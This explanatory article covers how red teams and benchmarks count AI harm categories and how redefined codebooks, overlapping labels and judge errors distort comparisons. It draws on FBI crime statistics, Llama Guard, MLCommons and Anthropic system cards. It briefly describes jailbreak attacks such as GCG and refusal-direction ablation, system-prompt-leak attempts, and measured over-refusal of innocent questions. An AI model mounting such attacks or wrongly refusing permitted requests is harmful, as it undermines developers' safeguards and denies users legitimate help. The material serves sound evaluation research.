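Changes among child codes can also leave the parent code's scope unchanged. The UN Statistics Division's *GSIM for Documenting Changes in Classification versions* includes a Statistics Canada label, "notification change", for a category whose lower levels change while its scope stays the same. If the team later merged the two codes under "harm to oneself", the label would apply to that parent, and its count would still be 45.

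A parent code's count also depends on software settings. In NVivo, a program for qualitative coding, parent and child codes are separate by default, according to QSR International's *Aggregate codes*. Turning on aggregation adds the child codes' material to the parent. If coders apply only the child codes "fraud" and "drugs", the count for the parent code "crime" is 0 by default and 80 with aggregation.

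### A redefinition in crime statistics

Official crime figures show how much a redefinition can change a count. In 2013 the FBI replaced a definition of rape that had been in use for some 80 years and that covered only female victims and required force. The new definition includes male victims, more kinds of sexual penetration, and offences without physical force. The FBI's *Rape addendum* applies both definitions to the same 2013 records, from police agencies using the National Incident-Based Reporting System. The count was 26,994 under the old definition and 38,250 under the new one, an increase of 41.7%. The FBI cautioned readers against taking such a rise as evidence of more violence.

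For this comparison, the FBI could add up the relevant NIBRS entries without rereading case files, because NIBRS already recorded the victim's sex and had separate codes for sodomy and sexual assault with an object. Many other agencies sent in only summary totals. Where states still used the old definition, the FBI estimated the new figures from the proportions in the NIBRS data.

A red team can prepare for redefinitions in the same way. If the team had given the 10 personal insults in the example their own code under "hate", it could have narrowed the category by moving that code to "other", without reading any transcripts. This works only if the new boundary follows one that the team has already coded.

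Keeping labels from both definitions can lead to double counting. Illinois State Police's *Updated Rape Information on the CDE* (2024) reproduces an FBI notice that the bureau's public data website had applied both definitions of rape at once and counted some cases twice. For 2017, the site showed 174,975 cases instead of 130,236. Because the error grew over time, the displayed count rose by almost 14% between 2017 and 2023, while the corrected count fell by about 7.5%.

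The red team in the example could make the same mistake by storing both versions' labels in one column. A search for "hate" would return 90 labels, 50 old and 40 new, for only 50 attempts.

### Merging codes that overlap

Adding 30 scams to 30 impersonations gives 60 only if each attempt has one label. Suppose that coders could use several, and that 12 attempts carried both, such as a request for an email in a bank's name asking for a password. The merged count is then

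30 + 30 − 12 = 48.

Of those 48 attempts, 18 have only the scam label, 18 have only the impersonation label, and 12 have both. The two old totals don't give the overlap, so they only narrow the merged count to between 30, if every attempt has both labels, and 60, if none does. The matrix still works if each combination of old labels gets its own row, with "scams and impersonation" as a row of 12.

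Analysts often merge codes because the codes overlap. Adding the old counts would be least accurate in these cases, since items with both codes would be counted twice. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, a 2026 study of AI safety classifiers, combined parts of nine datasets and merged categories that frequently occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination. The researchers found that mapping the old labels directly onto the new list introduced mismatches and noise, so they relabeled the entire collection, first with several language models and then with human experts.

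Qualitative coding programs count overlaps differently. ATLAS.ti's *Coding Data* explains that a folder's count is the number of passages that carry any of the codes inside it, so it can differ from the sum of those codes' counts. A folder containing the two old codes would show 48. In NVivo 12, a passage counts more than once if a coder has applied both a parent code and its child, according to QSR International's *Aggregate nodes (gather all content in a parent node)*. If coders had put 12 attempts under both "fraud" and a child code for scams, the parent's aggregated total would count each of them twice.

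Merging also discards detail. A fraud total of 60 doesn't show that 30 were scams and 30 were impersonations. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a classifier that groups 12 hazards from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, into seven categories. The developers merged some hazards because there was too little training data for them, and others because they shared features a classifier could detect. Violence and weapons, for example, became one category for physical harm, so a count of physical-harm attempts can't show how many involved weapons. The paper calls expanding the seven categories back into the original hazards "lossy".

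According to ATLAS.ti's *Merging Codes*, when an analyst merges codes, the program lists the absorbed codes in a comment on the surviving one. This is only a partial safeguard, because the team would also need to know each attempt's old label to undo the merge.

### When coders follow the name

Renaming a code doesn't change the count for attempts that already have a label, but it can change how coders label new ones. Version 2 renames "impersonation" to "fraud" and keeps the same definition, which includes a harmless note written in a neighbour's name. A coder who relies on the word "fraud" may well put such a note under "other". If that happens often, the fraud count will fall in the next round, even though the mix of attempts is the same.

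Researchers have measured how much language models rely on the names of codes when they act as coders. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) proposes one test that replaces informative names with meaningless ones and another that swaps names between definitions. A model that follows the definitions should pass both.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, gave every definition in three political codebooks the name of another category. They tested the small model Mistral-7B on 1,000 texts from each dataset, using ten different rearrangements of the names. With news reports about protests, on average 56% of its answers matched the original meaning of the names and 11% matched the new definitions. With sentences from party manifestos, the figures were 30% and 3%. In a smaller test, a model ten times larger followed the new definitions about a quarter of the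 time on the protest reports, but never on the manifestos.

A coder that relies on names may change its answers after a rename, when they should stay the same, and keep them after a redefinition, when they should change. In the example, such a model might still put nearly 50 attempts under the narrower "hate" code, and the team would wrongly conclude that the new definition made little difference.

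When Mishra and colleagues relabeled the examples in the prompt to match the rearranged definitions, Mistral-7B's average score rose from about 0.02 to between 0.49 and 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A team that narrows "hate" should therefore also relabel any example of a personal insult in its prompt. Further training on the original labels, by contrast, made models more likely to apply the old meanings in all six combinations of model and dataset.

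These swaps are much more drastic than most real revisions, since few teams would swap the definitions of two categories. They test whether a model accepts a new pairing of name and definition, not whether it can apply a slightly narrower boundary. The models were also fairly small, so the strongest current models may do better.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests a case closer to an ordinary redefinition, in which models that screen images must change their decisions when the safety policy changes. The models adapted only partly. Larger ones did better, but size alone was not enough. Policies on regulated goods and privacy were among the harder ones because they depend on finer details and exceptions. A model might therefore apply one redefined harm code correctly and largely ignore the change to another.

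Even the order of the codes can affect a model's answers. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) reversed the order of the entries in a codebook for political events without changing any names or definitions. On average, 21.2% of the answers from four small models changed, while accuracy stayed at about 62%. At that rate, reversing the codebook would change about 42 labels in 200 attempts, almost as many as the 47 that changed category in the invented revision. Some of those changes would cancel out in the totals. Still, a team that inserts "drugs" into an alphabetical list also shifts the codes after it, and a model might then change its answers on attempts unrelated to drugs.

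### A harm outside the old scope

All 20 drug attempts were under "other", where the team could find them. Suppose that version 3 adds "system prompt leaks", for attempts to make an assistant reveal its developer's hidden instructions. Under version 1, the team treated these as a security matter and removed them before coding. The old count for this harm is therefore unknown, not zero, and the team can't recover it by rereading the 200 attempts.

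If the team kept the removed transcripts and finds 25 such attempts, it can add them to the matrix in a new row called "not coded under version 1". The total then rises to 225. Hate still has 40 attempts, but its share falls from 20% to about 18%. If the team deleted the transcripts, it can report the new code only from version 3 onwards and has to leave the earlier figures blank.

NIBRS widened the scope of US crime figures in a similar way. According to the FBI's *Effects of NIBRS on Crime Statistics, 2019* (2023), the older summary system counted ten types of serious offence. NIBRS covers 71, including fraud and kidnapping. The FBI notes that the additional offences do not necessarily mean a marked increase in crime. To compare the two systems fairly, an analyst has to leave out the offences that only NIBRS covers.

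### More labels per attempt

A team can also change the counts without redefining any code, by allowing more labels on each attempt. Take the 48 attempts that involved scams, impersonation or both. Suppose coders may use only one label, for the more serious harm, and the team ranks scams above impersonation. The 12 attempts that involved both then count as scams, giving 30 scams and 18 impersonations. If the team later allows both labels, scams stay at 30 while impersonations rise by two-thirds, to 30.

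The FBI measured this effect by counting seven types of offence in its 2019 NIBRS data under two rules. Under its older system, police reported only the most serious offence in most incidents, with murder ranked highest and motor vehicle theft lowest. NIBRS allows up to ten offences per incident. The murder count was the same under both rules because no other offence could displace it. Without the one-offence rule, counts were 2.2% higher for rape, 3.5% higher for larceny and 4.5% higher for motor vehicle theft.

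By contrast, the burglary count fell by 2.2%, because the unit of counting also changed. The older system counted every storage unit that a burglar broke into, while NIBRS counts one burglary for the whole facility.

The increases were small because 88.4% of incidents involved only one offence. The US Congressional Research Service likewise notes that several studies of the switch to NIBRS found no significant change in reported crime rates. Harm counts could change more if attempts often combine several harms, as a quarter of the 48 attempts in the invented example do.

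The FBI could make its comparison because the NIBRS records listed every offence, which let it apply the one-offence rule afterwards. A red team that records every label that fits can do the same, provided it has a fixed order of severity. If it recorded only the most serious harm, it would have to reread the transcripts to find the others.

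## When two harm counts can be compared

Few readers of red-team results can do what the FBI did and compare two counts of the same records. They usually have figures from two rounds, two models or two companies, which differ in several ways at once.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared. They argue, using mostly jailbreaks as examples, that published comparisons often lack the evidence to show that one system is safer than another, or one attack more effective.

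### What a success rate estimates

Suppose one jailbreak method succeeds in 65% of tests on a model and another in 40%. Calling the first method better is a claim about untested prompts as well as the tested ones. Medical trials involve the same step. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, compared with 40% on the usual treatment, doctors want to know what would happen to other patients. The observed rates matter as estimates of an underlying quantity, which statisticians call an estimand.

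For a success rate, that quantity is the probability that an attack succeeds, and Chouldechova and colleagues define it with three components:

- The success criteria determine which replies count as undesirable.
- The distribution of attack goals determines which harmful requests the attacker makes, and in what proportions.
- The conditions cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

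Researchers must also choose how to combine the results of several tries at the same goal. In an actual test, a judge stands in for the success criteria and a list of prompts stands in for the distribution of goals.

Two rates can be meaningfully compared if the underlying quantities are comparable, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. A trial that compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail the first condition, however many patients it enrolled.

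Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a jailbreak study by Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for GCG, an established attack that adds an optimized string of characters to the prompt. For GCG, they judged one reply per prompt. For their own method, they generated 392 replies per prompt, using 49 settings of the model, and a scoring program picked the most promising one. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is

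1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98.

The 89% therefore mostly answers whether the model ever complies in hundreds of tries, while the 31% answers whether it complies in one.

Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models. The success rate for single replies stayed around 20% under most settings, but the rate for the best of 49 replies rose under settings that made the replies more varied. In another test, they sent one of the models 160 harmful prompts 50 times each, without any jailbreak, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in an earlier evaluation had scored 88% on that model, although with a different judge.

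A red team can create the same mismatch without any automated attack. If one round counts successful conversations and the next counts campaigns in which at least one conversation succeeded, the second success rate will probably be higher even if the model hasn't changed.

### Errors in the prompts and the judge

Even if two rates have comparable definitions, the prompts may not represent the intended goals. One large evaluation used ten prompts for each of 16 categories drawn from companies' usage policies. Attacks in the "Political Activities" category had a reported success rate above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI banned such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues read the category's ten prompts and judged that complying with one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The "Adult Content" prompts included a request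 for tips on using adult dating apps.

The judge can also distort a comparison. Let α be the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) the chance that the judge recognizes a real success, and FPR (the false positive rate) the chance that it counts a failure as a success. If these error rates are the same for all of a system's replies, the expected success rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally safe systems, where half of the attacks on each truly succeed. The judge is right about 80% of the replies from each system. Its errors differ, however, and the systems score 0.46 and 0.60. Those figures imply the following error rates:

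| | TPR | FPR | Expected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 |

System B looks worse only because the judge more often counts its replies as successes. This happens in practice too. The developers of one jailbreak reported that their judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

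Using the same judge for both systems is therefore not enough, and neither is a single figure for the judge's accuracy. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target system. An analyst who knows both error rates can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives 0.5 for both systems in the example. To learn the error rates, someone has to check a sample of each system's replies by hand against written success criteria.

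### From success rates to category counts

Chouldechova and colleagues do not discuss counts of harm categories, so applying their argument to these counts is an inference. Most parts of the argument do have a counterpart. The codebook definition corresponds to the success criteria, and the coder who applies it corresponds to the judge. If a team redefines "hate" between rounds, the two counts estimate different quantities, and even perfect coding would not make them comparable. If the definition stays the same but one coder is careless, the quantities are comparable but one of them is measured badly.

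Unlike success rates on a fixed list of prompts, counts also depend on the amount of testing and the testers' aims, as in the earlier table of two fraud rounds. Take a count of successful attempts. If each attempt aims at one harm, the number of true cases of harm k is

T(k) = n × a(k) × f(k),

where n is the number of attempts, a(k) is the share aimed at that harm, and f(k) is the fraction of those in which the model really produces it. Suppose a second round has twice as many attempts, and the share aimed at fraud is one and a half times as large, but the model fails half as often. The number of true fraud cases changes by a factor of 2 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.5. It rises by half, although the model has become much better at refusing.

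The judge and the coder then turn true cases into a reported count. For category j, the expected count is

C(j) = T(0) × p(0, j) + T(1) × p(1, j) + T(2) × p(2, j) + …

Here p(k, j) is the chance that a true case of harm k is counted in category j, and T(0) is the number of attempts that produced no harmful reply. The sum works like the one for the old-by-new matrix, except that it starts from what happened in each attempt instead of from an old label. True cases must be defined by a single reference definition so that the formula can compare teams with different codebooks.

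In the invented example below, two teams analyze the same 1,000 attempts on the same model and report how many produced fraud.

| What really happened | Attempts | Team A: chance of counting as fraud | Team A: count | Team B: chance of counting as fraud | Team B: count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 60 | 0.80 | 48 | 0.90 | 54 |
| Cybercrime | 40 | 0.20 | 8 | 0.50 | 20 |
| No harmful reply | 900 | 0.01 | 9 | 0.03 | 27 |
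| Total | 1,000 | | 65 | | 101 |

Team B reports 55% more fraud than Team A. Team B's codebook puts phishing emails under fraud, while Team A's puts them under cybercrime, which explains 12 of the 36 extra cases. Another 18 arise because Team B's judge wrongly counts 3% of harmless replies as fraud, compared with 1% for Team A's. This small difference matters because there are so many harmless replies. Team A's total is close to the true count of 60, but partly by luck, since it missed 12 real cases and wrongly counted 17 others.

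A difference between two counts can therefore have six sources:

| Source | Where it enters the formulas | How to check it or keep it the same |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | n | Report the total and compare rates |
| What testers aimed at | a(k) | Use the same goals, or compare success rates within a category |
| How often the model failed | f(k) | Run the same attacks on both models |
| Judge | p(k, j) | Use one judge, and check its errors on each model |
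| Coder | p(k, j) | Have the same coder label a sample from both sets |
| Codebook | p(k, j) | Code both sets under one version |

Most readers want to know about the third source, which varies with the testers' skill. They can't separate the effects of the six sources from two published totals alone. To attribute a difference to the model, a team has to keep the other five sources the same or measure their effects.

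### Where papers get their definitions of harm

Readers can check whether two studies used the same success criteria only if they can find those criteria. For *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) looked for success criteria in 76 red-teaming papers. They selected these from 433 papers found in a June 2025 search of major language-processing, human–computer interaction and AI venues, keeping those that tested text-based models or agents and met their other inclusion requirements.

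Of the 76 papers, 66 reported an attack success rate, but only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 took a definition from earlier work, 18 left the definition to the judging model, and 23 gave none. Some papers combined approaches, such as an earlier definition and a rating scale. For harm categories, 53 papers reused an existing list, four proposed a new one and 19 used none. The reused lists came from datasets, safety classifiers, company policies and a US executive order.

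The judging program, which Wan and colleagues call an evaluator, therefore often supplies the definition as well. Safety classifiers appeared in 39 papers, language models acting as judges in 35, lists of refusal phrases in 14 and human annotation in 13. A judge prompt could be a long set of rules or a one-line request to rate harm from 1 to 5.

Borrowing a definition can help comparison if two papers borrow the same one and apply it in the same way. It becomes a problem when a paper names a familiar dataset but not the criterion its evaluator used. The review covered published research, so it doesn't show how common this is in companies' reports. One author coded each paper before the two reviewers checked the codes together, so there is no figure for how often they would have agreed if they had coded separately.

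### Eight evaluators on the same replies

Wan and colleagues then tested how much the choice of evaluator matters. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, the dataset that papers in their review reused most often, and ran two attacks on two older open models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The attacks were GCG and refusal-direction ablation, which changes the model's internal processing to suppress refusals. Together they produced 2,080 replies.

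Eight evaluators judged the same replies. One counted a reply as a success if it contained none of 37 listed refusal phrases. Three were classifiers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, the HarmBench classifier and OpenAI Moderation. The other four were prompts for GPT-4o, two with stated harm criteria and two without. The first author also labeled the 1,040 GCG replies by hand and found 48 successes.

The table shows the success rates for GCG. "Missed" means that the evaluator rejected a reply that the annotator had labeled a success, and "added" means the reverse. Both columns combine the two models.

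| Evaluator | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Missed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes/no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
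| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes/no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The rates range from 1.9% to 7.7%, and both extremes come from the same 520 Llama-3 replies, in which the HarmBench classifier counted 10 successes and OpenAI Moderation counted 40. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, rejecting 918 and accepting 10, but the remaining 112 included 39 of the 48 successes that the annotator had found.

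The same two evaluators ranked the models differently. The HarmBench classifier's figures showed Llama-2 as more vulnerable (4.4%, against 1.9% for Llama-3), while OpenAI Moderation's showed Llama-3 as more vulnerable (7.7%, against 3.5% for Llama-2). Only the OpenAI Moderation gap remained statistically significant after Wan and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The human labels showed little difference between the models, and the other six evaluators' figures for them were within one percentage point of each other.

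OpenAI Moderation has no misinformation category. Of the 35 successes it missed, 23 were replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. Those 23 are almost half of all the successes the annotator found. A red team that used this tool as its coder would have no misinformation count, and its overall total could look reassuringly low. A reader might wrongly conclude that the model rarely produces misinformation.

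The tool's missing category does not explain its high figure for Llama-3. Of the 40 Llama-3 replies it flagged, the annotator had not counted 34, and 32 of those 34 contained refusal phrases. Most were replies to requests about bombs or other weapons. OpenAI Moderation scores the reply without the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. In the formula, the codebook's gap made the chance of counting misinformation very low, while the judge's errors raised the chance of counting harmless replies, so the two problems partly cancelled out in the total.

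Misinformation also lowered the HarmBench classifier's figure. The classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama-3 successes, and 14 of the 16 were replies to misinformation requests. It counts a reply only if the reply is an unambiguous example of the requested behaviour, so its standard may be stricter than the annotator's.

Two evaluators can flag the same reply but assign it to different harm categories. In one case, Llama-3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and one of the GPT-4o judges treated it as parody. An analyst could therefore count the same attempt under violence, under misinformation if sorting by the request, or not at all.

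Wan and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to evaluators giving different weight to whether the model did what the user asked and whether its reply could cause harm. Their own guideline combined the two criteria. For serious requests, such as those about weapons, a reply with steps towards the goal counted even if the steps would not work. For fake news, the content also had to be plausibly capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes did not count.

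The cutoff on a rating scale also had a large effect on the success rate. Wan and colleagues found a rate of 4.6% when they counted ratings of 3 or more on a five-point scale, but 1.3% when they counted only ratings of 5.

One person assigned the human labels, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point, not as the truth. Another annotator might have counted the pirate story. The disagreement between evaluators does not depend on those labels, because every evaluator saw the same replies. That disagreement might be larger or smaller with newer models or another set of requests, especially one with less misinformation.

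### Same names in MLCommons' two lists

Organizations that publish their categories make comparison easier, but readers still have to compare the definitions. MLCommons revised its hazard list between two versions of the benchmark now called AILuminate. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) lists 13 categories, of which the benchmark tested seven. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which tests all 12 of its categories. MLCommons moved elections, previously a separate category, into "Specialized Advice".

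Many names stayed almost the same while the contents changed:

| Category | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | Covers demeaning remarks, physical and emotional harm, and exclusion, when aimed at people for protected characteristics | Covers demeaning or dehumanizing people for sensitive personal characteristics |
| Violent crimes | Lists violence against people | Also lists violence against animals |
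| Sex-related crimes | Lists prostitution and indecent exposure | Lists neither, but adds bestiality |
| Suicide and self-harm | Lists dangerous challenges, and excludes disordered eating that causes no serious harm | Lists disordered eating without that exception, and does not list dangerous challenges |

Some differences in the table may be smaller than they look, because version 1.0 gives examples instead of complete lists. The change to the hate category is clearer. Version 0.5 lists murder and genocide among its subcategories of hate, while version 1.0 puts hate-motivated violent crimes under "Violent Crimes" and other hate-motivated crimes under "Nonviolent Crimes". A reply that encourages an attack on a mosque could therefore belong to a different category in each version.

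Version 0.5 is also ambiguous about child abuse. It lists non-sexual child abuse as a non-violent crime, but one of its rules for resolving conflicts assigns physical abuse of children to violent crimes. Version 1.0 lists child abuse under violent crimes. A reader who compared only the lists of examples would think the whole topic had moved, although the rule in version 0.5 already counted physical abuse as a violent crime.

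The figures for each category also depend on how MLCommons chooses its prompts. In version 1.0, each prompt belongs to one category, and the official test has 1,000 prompts per category. Annotators decide only whether a reply breaks any category's rules. If a prompt about hate leads the model to reveal someone's home address, the reply counts as a failure on a hate prompt. A category's figure therefore describes how a model handles prompts on that topic, and the harm in its replies may be of a different kind.

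MLCommons also replaced the prompts. For version 0.5, it combined short phrases with templates to produce 43,090 simple prompts. For version 1.0, suppliers wrote new ones, including some in which the user gives the model a misleading reason to comply. A model could score worse on "Hate" because the newer prompts were harder, even though the definition had become narrower.

MLCommons does not encourage comparison between the two versions. Vidgen and colleagues warned against using version 0.5 to assess safety at all. Their rules require publishers to give the version number and to label results from withdrawn versions as obsolete. Researchers may still publish new results from an old version if they also report results from the newest one. They then have results from both versions for the same model, which is far more useful than an old-version figure for one model and a new-version figure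 for another.

### Successive versions of Llama Guard

Meta's Llama Guard is a family of language models that classify prompts and replies as safe or unsafe and name the categories involved. Red teams can use it as both judge and coder, and ten papers in the review by Wan and colleagues used it. A team that upgrades to a new version may therefore change its judge, coder and codebook at once.

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first version, which had six categories. One of them, "Violence & Hate", combined two harms that later versions separate. Another, "Criminal Planning", covered crimes such as arson and kidnapping that fit no other category. To train the model, the team took opening prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data and had Meta's red teamers label 13,997 of them, along with new replies from a Llama model. The red teamers put 3,915 prompts under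 "Criminal Planning", 58% of those they considered unsafe, and only 89 under self-harm.

In Anthropic's own 2022 tagging, discrimination and hate speech were among the most common topics. The crime category's lead in Meta's data may partly reflect the broad fallback category, but the two teams also chose different samples, read different amounts of each conversation and used different coders. The totals alone don't show how much each factor mattered.

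The second version has 11 categories, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page for Llama Guard 2. Kidnapping now belongs to "Violent Crimes" and arson to "Non-Violent Crimes". The self-harm rule also changed. In the first version, if a user expressed an intent to harm themselves, any reply without links to health resources was inappropriate, even a fully supportive one. The second version prohibits content that enables, encourages or excuses self-harm. A supportive reply without links would violate only the first rule, so the self-harm count could fall even if model outputs stayed the same.

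The third version has 14 categories. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page for Llama Guard 4 reproduces the list, which adds "Defamation", "Elections" and "Code Interpreter Abuse". The definitions of the 11 older categories stayed the same, but their code numbers did not:

| Code | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| S5 | Specialized Advice | Defamation |
| S8 | Indiscriminate Weapons | Intellectual Property |
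| S9 | Hate | Indiscriminate Weapons |
| S10 | Self-Harm | Hate |

Llama Guard returns these numbers, not the names. If a team's counting script still treats S9 as hate after the upgrade, it will report requests for nerve gas as hate. Storing the version and the category name with each label prevents this.

Even with identical definitions, a new version of a classifier can label attempts differently because it is a different model. *GuardSet-X* (2025) tested 19 safety classifiers and found that newer ones tended to cover more risks but could perform worse on common categories. A drop in the hate count after an upgrade could therefore mean the new version misses more cases.

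### Comparing two organizations

Shared standards reduce these problems only if everyone applies them the same way. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card describes Llama Guard 3 as aligned with the MLCommons taxonomy, and *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024), which covers conversations with images, bases its categories on the same taxonomy. But the text model's definitions list human trafficking under "Sex Crimes", while the image version lists labour trafficking under non-violent crimes. A request for help forcing people to work on a farm could therefore count as a sex crime in one and a non-violent crime in the other.

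MLCommons and Meta differ even more on elections. Meta's policy for Llama Guard 3 prohibits incorrect information about voting. Version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark requires a disclaimer on electoral advice, and its annotators must ignore whether the advice is accurate. A reply that gives the correct polling date without a disclaimer breaks only the MLCommons rule, while one that gives the wrong date and advises the user to check with the authorities breaks only Meta's. Two organizations using these rules could each count five failures in the same ten replies and disagree about every reply.

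Inan and colleagues also noted that even if two lists of categories matched perfectly, the policies behind them could set different limits on what is acceptable. They therefore did not try to match Llama Guard's categories one by one with those of other tools. When they tested it on other organizations' data, they gave it the categories that went with those data.

Some benchmarks test categories of harm that others leave out. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists 45 mid-level risk categories drawn from government regulations and company policies, and reports how many of them three other benchmarks cover. HarmBench covered 12, HEx-PHI 23 and SALAD-Bench 32. For 21 of the 45, at most one of the three had any tests. A lower total on HarmBench could therefore reflect its narrower range of topics, and a fair comparison would start by leaving out the categories that only one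 benchmark covers.

Equal counts can also include failures of different severity. If two companies each report ten failures under "Non-Violent Crimes", one might have found ten fake reviews and the other ten working pieces of malware. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail proportions. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

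### When a coarse comparison survives

Few real comparisons would meet a strict reading of all these requirements, so a critic could object that they rule out too much. The experiment by Wan and colleagues supports that objection. On both models, all eight evaluators gave refusal-direction ablation a success rate of at least 65.8% and GCG a rate of at most 7.7%. Any one evaluator's results would have been enough to show which attack succeeded more often in this experiment.

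The formula for judge error helps explain why large gaps are more reliable. If the judge has the same error rates for both sets of replies, the observed gap is

(TPR − FPR) × (α₁ − α₂).

If the judge has the same error rates on both sets and is more likely to flag a real success than a failure, its errors shrink the gap but do not reverse it. A judge with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1 would turn a true gap of 80 points into 56. Error rates that differ between the sets can reverse the order, but the differences would have to be very large to do so with a gap of that size.

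The size of a gap does not show its cause, though. Wan and colleagues ran GCG with less computation than its inventors had used, so a more thorough run might have narrowed the gap. They used the same requests and models for both attacks, which kept the number of attempts and their goals constant, as reports from two companies rarely do.

In the same experiment, two evaluators produced a fourfold difference on identical replies. A company with a published rate of 2% therefore hasn't shown that its model is safer than a competitor's model with a rate of 8%, unless both companies used the same evaluator or checked how their evaluators differ. Wan and colleagues suggest reporting results under more than one evaluator to see whether the conclusion holds.

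Broader categories can also make a comparison possible. An analyst comparing the two MLCommons versions could combine hate, violent crimes and non-violent crimes into one group. Hate-motivated murder would then fall in that group in both versions, but there would be no separate figure for hate. The versions also use different prompts, so the analyst would still need to run both models on the same version.

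Chouldechova and colleagues do not require comparable counts from red teaming that aims to show that a failure is possible or to discover unexpected kinds of failure. One transcript in which a chatbot gives working instructions for a nerve agent is enough reason to act, whatever the count in the previous round.

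## Changed categories in one company's reports on successive models

With each major model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and safety tests. In 2026 the company changed its harm categories several times, and it usually reran older models on the changed tests. The same model therefore appears in several cards with different scores, which lets a reader estimate how much of the difference came from the test.

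All the models below are versions of Claude. Opus, Sonnet, Haiku, Mythos and Fable are the names of Anthropic's model lines.

### How the tests work

The harm figures in these cards come from prompts that Anthropic writes in advance for each policy area, not from attempts that analysts sorted afterwards. Anthropic sends the same prompts to every model and grades the replies. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from early February, describes a main set of 6,000 handwritten prompts on 15 topics. Some ask for something harmful, and others are innocent questions on sensitive subjects. The headline figure is the harmless response rate, the share of harmful requests that got a harmless reply.

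A changed category therefore changes the test as well as the labels. When Anthropic adds a category for drugs, it adds new prompts, so the overall rate can change. If w(k) is the share of prompts in category k and h(k) is the harmless rate there, the overall rate is

H = w(1) × h(1) + w(2) × h(2) + …

A new category with a low h(k) pulls H down even if the model answers every old prompt exactly as before.

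In the February card, Opus 4.6 wrongly refused 0.68% of innocent questions on the main test but only 0.04% on a second test designed to be harder. Anthropic had just added Hindi prompts and a category for high-yield explosives to the main test. The company says the difference is probably because the harder test was only in English and had no explosives category, where Opus 4.6 was more cautious than elsewhere.

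The cards also report multi-turn tests, in which a Claude model plays a user who tries to steer a conversation towards harm. Policy experts write the user's persona, aims and tactics, and a grader applies a rubric to the whole conversation. In February there were 98 test cases in 10 risk areas, and Anthropic ran each one 10 times. It described the tests as a way to compare models at a given time and said they were "not intended as static benchmarks".

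### Three changes in April

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, lists three changes to the single-turn tests, which use one prompt and one reply:

- Anthropic added a category for illegal and controlled substances.
- It split disordered eating from suicide and self-harm.
- It merged its evaluations of child grooming and child sexualization into one on child sexual abuse and exploitation, to match a revised internal policy.

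When Anthropic split the self-harm category, it also changed the test prompts. In February, Opus 4.6 scored 99.75% on the combined category. In April, it scored 99.41% on suicide and self-harm and 98.55% on disordered eating. If Anthropic had only divided the old prompts, the February figure would be a weighted average of the two April figures, but it is higher than both. Sonnet 4.6 shows the same pattern, with 99.73% before the split and 99.48% and 98.07% after it. The main reason is probably that Anthropic created new prompt sets for disordered eating, which had been a small part of the old category. The slight drop in the remaining self-harm category could be due to chance.

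The merger made little difference to the scores. Opus 4.6 went from 99.95% on child safety to 99.86%, and Sonnet 4.6 from 99.96% to 99.95%, both within the margins of error.

### Following one model from card to card

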